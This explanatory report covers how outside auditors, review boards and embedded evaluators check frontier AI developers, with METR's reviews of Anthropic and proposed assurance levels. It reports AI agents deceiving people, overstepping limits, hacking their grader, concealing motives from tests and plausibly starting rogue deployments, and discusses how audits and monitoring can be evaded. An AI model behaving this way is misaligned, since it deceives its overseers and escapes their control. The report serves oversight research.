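# External Audits and Independent Review Boards as Voluntary Safeguards for Generative AI

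## What are these safeguards, and why would a company accept them?

External audits, independent review boards and supervised promises are three ways for a developer of generative AI to let outsiders check its work when no law requires it. Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or other media on request. The most important developers are the few "frontier developers" that build the most capable general-purpose systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They already test their own models, and these safeguards add someone outside the company who can, at least in principle, contradict it.

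In an external audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, with access to material that the public does not see. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The section covered the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automated research and development. The evidence in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

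A review board is a standing body that examines a company's decisions and can advise on, delay or block them. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord calls for an independent committee of each company's board of directors to receive reports from the safety teams and auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee is a permanent review body, but its members are directors of the company they oversee, and Mascellino mentions no power to stop a release.

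The third form, a supervised voluntary safeguard, is a protective measure that a company promises without being legally required to and that an outside body checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." Without an outside body, the safeguard is only a promise. Some of the safety commitments that seven companies made to the White House in 2023 called for third-party oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not settle who would do the auditing.

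### Evaluations, audits and boards

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI so far has consisted of external evaluations, which are tests of an AI system by an organisation outside the company that built it. People often call these audits, which causes confusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms more carefully. It uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, which is broader than the everyday sense. An audit is a systematic process that can draw on both. A qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, and then gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

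Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator questions the model and measures how useful its answers would be for that purpose. An auditor examines the evidence for the company's claim that its safeguards block such help, and checks whether staff followed the company's own policy. If the company wants to launch next week and the auditor still has doubts, a review board judges whether the launch should wait.

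A good test result is therefore only limited evidence that a system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too new for them to certify safety. Audits share some of this weakness because they rely on the same tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

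### The gap between the developer and everyone else

A developer knows how it trained a model, which internal tests went badly and what its staff argued about before launch, while users, investors and governments see the finished product and whatever the company publishes about it. Most of the published information is in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy that specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card (some companies write "model card") accompanies a particular model and describes its behaviour, its risks and the tests used to assess them. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how risky its models currently are.

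These documents can be very long and still not close the gap. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside testers only in the abstract, and that in some cases the company did not name them at all.

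Companies can let a few trusted outsiders read confidential material and publish their conclusions. Publishing all of the material would not be sensible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This position suits the company, but it is correct, and Brundage and colleagues accept it even though they want much more scrutiny. They expect confidential information to matter more over time, since developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and may withhold details that would help people break safeguards.

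The company that judges whether a model is safe enough also has a large financial stake in releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives spur a "race to the bottom." Buyers cannot easily correct for this. If they can't tell whether a company's safety claims rest on careful testing, a rival can make the same claims as a careful company while spending less on testing.

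How far an outsider can close the gap depends on access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer. White-box access opens the full internals, including the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. According to Brundage and colleagues' survey, most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Black-box testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is a poor basis for concluding that the model lacks it. Auditors also need access to a company's records, procedures and people, because many of an audit's questions concern these rather than the model.

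### From training to release, and after

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, explains why this is too late. Serious risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was working towards an embedded role when it published this, so it had an interest in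 the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

The path begins with training, during which the developer saves intermediate versions of the model. At this stage, outsiders can examine what the training rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of the organisation's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Outsiders can also examine the developer's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for the research group to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task).

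The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often before any public release. During this stage, a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. In a separate exercise at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

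Testing before release is the most familiar way for outsiders to examine a model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how this worked at Anthropic, which gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model. Outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final version. According to Anthropic, the connection the evaluators used kept no record of their test content.

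The company then decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the model. Its safety framework should guide this decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers requirements for mitigation and risk evaluation. The developer applies safeguards, assesses how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check the capability tests and the safeguards, but the developer makes the final judgement unless it has given a review board the power to block deployment.

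Review needs to continue after release because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they found that companies frequently update their systems without inviting outsiders back. They propose that a finding lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold.

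### What "non-regulatory" means

A check is non-regulatory when no law compels it. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he says of AI companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". President Trump called the September accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

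Other pressures can still lead a company to accept an audit. A contract can bind both a developer and an evaluator, though Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. Large customers may demand an audit before they buy a model, and insurers may demand one before they write a policy. Investors also have reasons to want audits. Kahn points out that a leading developer that goes public without them could face shareholder lawsuits if something later goes wrong. These were mostly predictions when Brundage and Kahn made them in January 2026, and they are much weaker evidence of pressure than actual demands from insurers would be.

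The threat of law puts more immediate pressure on companies. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The accord's signatories accepted that turning their measures into law may eventually make sense, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. The European Union's rules are close to the line between voluntary and mandatory. Its AI Act does not explicitly require audits of developers' evaluation procedures, but the code of practice that accompanies the Act says developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access.

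### Why companies agree, and why they hold back

The most obvious reason for a company to accept these safeguards is that outsiders find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States identified safety problems before release, which the developers then dealt with. A fault is cheaper to fix at that stage than after an accident. OpenAI similarly says that its own external testing helps validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust.

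The trust an audit builds can help a developer win contracts from governments and regulated industries. An audit also gives insurers information they can use to price the risk of AI-related harm, which some of them exclude from coverage altogether. In court, it may serve as evidence that the company took reasonable care. A company may also hope that visible self-restraint will hold off stricter rules, or at least shape them. Rivalry is another motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators as a response to Anthropic's.

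But outside review costs money, and higher levels of assurance cost more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Thorough outside testing can also delay a launch while competitors ship. An accident at one company damages confidence in all of them, so part of the benefit of review goes to the whole industry, and each developer has some reason to let the others pay for it.

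Leaks are another worry, because a useful auditor sees information that competitors would want. OpenAI's first embedded programme reflects this caution. Researchers told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Staff at one of these, Apollo, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

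Embarrassment may be the hardest risk of outside review to plan for. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development, and according to NPR some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. A company that invites scrutiny to avoid stricter rules can end up strengthening the case for them. This helps explain why developers bargain over the scope, timing and publication of outside reviews.

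### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies made the first voluntary commitments to the White House, a date recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents.
- 12 September 2023: The White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts.
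- 28 October 2025: METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at the lowest assurance level.
- 15 January 2026: Brundage launched AVERI and, with his co-authors, published the proposal for frontier AI auditing.
- February and March 2026: METR ran its pilot on internal AI agents with four developers.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.
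- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the White House accord.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.
- 16 November 2026: In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.
- 3 December 2026: The White House published deadlines for the accord, and by the account of Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027.

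## How is an external audit carried out?

The six companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 will probably have to work out much of the procedure as they go. In January, Brundage and colleagues found that no criteria for auditing frontier AI were universally accepted or detailed enough for an audit. They proposed steps modelled on audits in other industries. The company and the auditor first agree on scope and access. The auditor then gathers and weighs evidence, gives the company a chance to correct factual errors, and reports conclusions that expire when the system changes. METR has already gone through most of these steps with Anthropic.

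### Agreeing what to check

An outside assessor can do different jobs for a developer, and the contract has to specify which. The Frontier Model Forum divides these jobs into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Each method has limits. Rerunning tests is expensive, and a model may answer the same question differently the second time. A review of test design will not find a bug in the test's code. A review of the whole argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may not match how they behave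 under stress.

For robustness, assessors use their own methods. They may design new tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. This can expose risks the developer overlooked, but the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so a better team might break a safeguard that another team could not.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design its internal tests. This help may be valuable, but it isn't an audit, because the outsiders are doing part of the developer's own testing, which somebody else still needs to check.

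The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose combine confirmation and robustness, since auditors check the company's claims with methods they choose themselves. The contract names the risks and systems in scope, and the auditor should record any exclusions and the reasons for them. The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

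Choosing the standards to audit against is harder. Auditors can use laws, industry practice and the company's own safety framework, but existing laws mostly require a company to have some policy and set few requirements for how strict it must be. An auditor who measures a company only against its own framework could find that it complies fully even if the framework is weak. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the results. Auditors should still be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

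### Access and security terms

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it. Evaluators sometimes have very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there.

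Hackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

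Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use. Auditors sign non-disclosure agreements and work through temporary accounts that expire automatically. They see only what their role requires, and the system logs which files they open. They read the most sensitive documents in a room on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues add the "clean team", an arrangement from company mergers in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

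Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to pass. One technical approach is a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the company. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

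A company may still refuse an auditor's request. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do. They also want a quick route to mediation, because a long dispute over access can stall an audit as much as a refusal can.

### Gathering the evidence

Auditors draw on tests, documents and interviews. Some official guidance already exists for the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells third-party evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they choose the questions and the number of trials. They should also check whether the questions were in the model's training data, which would inflate its score, and put real effort into getting the model's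 best performance. If software grades the answers, people should also grade a representative sample to check whether the software is reliable. The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, so auditors need other sources for checking a company's protections.

Auditors can learn how a company made its decisions from documents such as incident reports, meeting notes, internal risk assessments and records of how it used its computing power. For its review of Anthropic's automation risks, published in May 2026, the nonprofit METR received a list of the questions in Anthropic's staff survey on internal model use, with details of the follow-up. An outsider who has the questions can judge whether the survey could support the conclusions the company drew from it.

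Interviews help auditors understand the documents and test their accuracy. For example, a release checklist may show every check as complete, but the engineer who filled it in may remember that two were done after the launch. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at the second of their four levels interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, largely to check whether practice matches policy.

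### Corrections, conclusions and expiry

The company should see the draft findings before the auditor publishes them, because it may know that a figure is wrong or that the auditor overlooked a document. Seeing the draft also lets the company press for a more favourable verdict, so Brundage and colleagues want comments only at fixed points in the process, with the company's objections and the auditor's replies on record. METR took a step towards this in May 2026 by publishing both the original and the updated version of its review, each with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another update if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

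The final report should state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The conclusion need not be a simple pass or fail, which can hide disagreement on specific points. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by that date.

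That conclusion described models from almost four months earlier, which is a long time in this industry. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly things change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the live system for changes. They would specify the model version, safety settings and type of deployment that each finding depends on. Nobody has settled how large a change should invalidate a finding. An auditor would never finish if every small update did so, but a company could loosen a safeguard and keep its certificate if only a new model did.

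### METR's review of the sabotage report

The fullest public example of these steps is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its argument covered nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and secretly weakening safety research. The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October.

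METR received three kinds of non-public evidence:

- Existing internal material: the full risk report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.
- Written answers to the reviewers' questions.
- Spoken answers from key employees in interviews.

The reviewers also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that their conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability, and another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought. The second matters because a model penalised this way might keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details,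 Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This case shows how a cooperative audit can help. The follow-up question led Anthropic to investigate and find a mistake it had not noticed. On other points the reviewers had less evidence. They could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. To check for misrepresentation, they asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic agreed. By publication they had completed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency, but one person can't know everything that happens in a large company.

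METR agreed that catastrophic sabotage risk from both models was low, that each of the nine routes added little to it, and that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so any dangerous motive would probably show. The reviewers replied that concealing a motive might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model, almost as an instinct, to recognise tests and never mention the motive. They therefore considered good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company supposed. They still thought such concealment unlikely in Opus 4, given its limited abilities and their experience with earlier models.

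An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the original issues before publication. If anything, the drop in the totals understates the fixes, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

### How a correct audit can mislead

The sabotage review covered two models and others like them. An audit of that kind can be right about everything it examines and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. To illustrate them, suppose a company runs a popular chatbot behind a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers, and claims that "our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests". An auditor tests the filter on the chatbot and confirms the figure.

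Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines only the company's most visible system. The company may also have research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If a filter protects only the public chatbot, auditing the chatbot does not show how well the other systems are protected.

Configuration drift occurs when the settings around a model change while the model stays the same. For example, a month after the audit, an engineer might make the filter less strict because customers complain that the chatbot refuses too many innocent questions, or the company might connect the chatbot to a new search tool. The audit's 99% figure would then no longer apply to the live system. It may never have applied if the auditor worked on a test copy that differed from the live one.

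Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A user might split a dangerous request into six harmless-looking questions and ask each in a different chat, so the filter blocks none of them. Software that lets the model take a long series of actions creates similar weaknesses. Conversely, a model that looks alarming in isolation may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system.

The last problem is that the company may guard the chatbot closely but leave the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filter. Such theft is a realistic concern, since Brundage and colleagues point to at least two frontier developers that have had AI research secrets stolen.

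Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, though they concede that this is hard to do. Their argument rests mostly on logic, because there have been too few frontier AI audits to show how often partial ones mislead people in practice. But the filter example doesn't depend on unusual assumptions, and companies do run many versions of their models at once.

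### The four assurance levels

Examining everything would be slow and expensive, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead of one standard. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level before it. In the table, "red-teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

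| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can catch | Cannot rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and filters on or off; some internal information about the audited system | Private capability tests; limited red-teaming; document review; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible now |
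| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Rerunning some company tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
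| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data and computing records; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major secret training runs; material misrepresentation | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
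| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; facilities and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Their dates for when the top two levels could be ready depend on large investments starting soon, and they describe AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

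The main dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may well catch mistakes but will seldom catch a company that is trying to deceive them. At AAL-1, they largely accept the company's statements as true. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence, but only from some parts of the company, and they assume that those parts are typical and that nobody is deceiving them.

Sampling works well against carelessness because careless mistakes tend to be scattered. If a company has 200 deployments of its models and 20 are badly configured, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one. If the company is hiding a single deployment, the chance of finding it is 10%, or zero if the company drew up the list the auditor samples from and left that deployment off.

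AAL-3 and AAL-4 are largely attempts to get a complete list. Auditors would, for example, check whether the uses a company reports account for all of its computing power. A complete list is difficult to get because small acts can matter enormously. Someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

### One claim at all four levels

The invented filter shows how much the levels differ in practice. Before testing anything, the auditor has to find out what "blocks 99% of dangerous requests" means. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who rephrased a request 100 times would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But persistence matters, so the filter could be a weak defence against a patient user even if the claim is accurate.

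For an AAL-1 audit, the auditor spends three weeks sending the chatbot 500 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 495, or 99%. With a sample of this size, the true share that gets through could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%, and this range applies only to requests like the ones the auditor thought to send. The auditor can also switch the filter off to see how many of the requests the model would have refused anyway. The auditor can fairly conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence against the claim, but is relying on the company's statement that customers get the version tested.

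At AAL-2 the auditor stays for months and obtains the records behind the company's figure. They show that engineers tested the filter on six sets of requests and published only the best result. Across all six, the filter blocked 96%. The auditor reruns some of the tests, gets similar numbers, and confirms that the audited model matches the one in public use. An engineer mentions in an interview that the team relaxes the filter when complaints accumulate, which company policy forbids. But the auditor would probably miss an unfiltered copy that executives have quietly supplied to one large customer.

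AAL-3 gives the auditor a good chance of finding that copy. The computing records show a group of machines running a model that doesn't belong to any listed product, and the auditor has the authority to investigate. Monitoring software also sends an alert whenever someone relaxes the filter, and the audit's conclusion is suspended until the auditor has investigated the change. Both checks depend on the records being genuine.

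An auditor at AAL-4, the highest assurance level, would verify that the filter stands in front of every running copy of the model rather than assume it. The chips would produce cryptographic proof of the software they are running, separate teams would check that proof independently, and inspectors would arrive unannounced to confirm that no other machines exist. If these methods worked, the auditor could be very confident that the filter covers every copy. The filter would still let through 4% of dangerous requests, so the auditor could still conclude that the safeguard is poor.

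### The Frontier Risk Report

The sabotage review tested an argument that Anthropic had written about particular models. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, started from METR's own question of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. In the Forum's terms, the report was closer to robustness than to confirmation.

According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR had access to the models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, their alignment and the controls on them. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarised its findings across all four companies.

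METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, describes the evidence the researchers used. They judged what the agents could do from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies told them about how staff used agents internally. One of the challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure. They judged what the agents might try to do from real incidents of deception and overreach, which they collected from public documents, private disclosures by the companies, and their own tests, where agents sometimes cheated. They gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

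METR's main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. The researchers knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

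METR told its supporters that this was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. It had an incentive to say so, but the design does answer some of the objections to partial audits, because the assessment covered more than public products and its timing did not depend on a launch. It was weaker at detecting deception. Some of the evidence was the companies' own accounts of how they used agents and what had gone wrong, so a company might have concealed a serious incident without being caught.

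The findings also applied only for a short time, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

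## What do evaluators embedded inside a company see and do?

METR's Frontier Risk Report relied partly on what four developers chose to disclose about their own AI agents. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months, with access close to that of its staff, and can look at the records directly. Most earlier testing involved less access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone on long tasks. These tests took place before release and mostly measured what the model could do, so they revealed little about how OpenAI was already using it.

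### The case against testing only the finished model

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public sees it. Apollo Research used the same reasoning in September 2026 to argue that evaluators should work inside AI companies.

Apollo pointed to the procedures around a model as well as the late timing of most outside tests. Two companies could run identical models and face very different dangers if one monitored all its agents and the other monitored half. An evaluator who receives only the model can't tell which company it came from or learn what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

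Another problem is that some models recognise tests. Evaluators inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect it is being tested. They can also compare versions saved during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that as training continues, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions. A test of the finished model would show the result of that trend but not how it developed.

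All this makes a good case for giving evaluators earlier access and company records, but a weaker case for embedding them in the company. METR learned much of what it reported about internal deployment at four companies by testing their models and reading information they supplied, although it also used findings from one embedded exercise. The better reason for embedding evaluators is that outsiders don't always know what to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots."

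### The September 2026 pledges

The pledges followed a bad summer for the industry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reports that several current Anthropic employees supported the post.

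On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

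The essay proposes embedded evaluators as the first step, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. This order makes sense because if companies agree to slow down, each needs a way to know that the others are doing it. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

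Anthropic committed to this step alone and with immediate effect. According to Nolan, "employee-like access" meant that evaluators would work inside the company permanently, see what its own risk-assessment teams see, and publish without its editorial control. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. NPR describes the promise as "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

The phrase is vague because employees of the same company have different access. A safety researcher may be able to read training records that a salesperson cannot open. Anthropic's version at least names a group of employees whose access outsiders can use for comparison. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

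### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic later also compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. Their daily work is similar in that both groups see decisions while the company is making them and answer to an outside employer.

But a bank examiner works for a regulator with the legal power to fine the bank or order it to change its practices, and the bank can't send the examiner home. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and also considers METR too small and too close to the company to act as a check. Gyges is plainly right about authority. If METR found something alarming and Anthropic disagreed, METR could not make Anthropic stop.

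Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, but METR can publish its own, so it can embarrass a company even though it can't give the company orders. Throwing METR out would also do some damage to Anthropic's reputation. It is hard to say how much that would restrain a company in a close commercial race, and it hasn't yet been tested.

Gyges goes further and writes that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That claim is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's later actions. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has also set a target date of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments acted on that proposal, the comparison with banking would be much more accurate.

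### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

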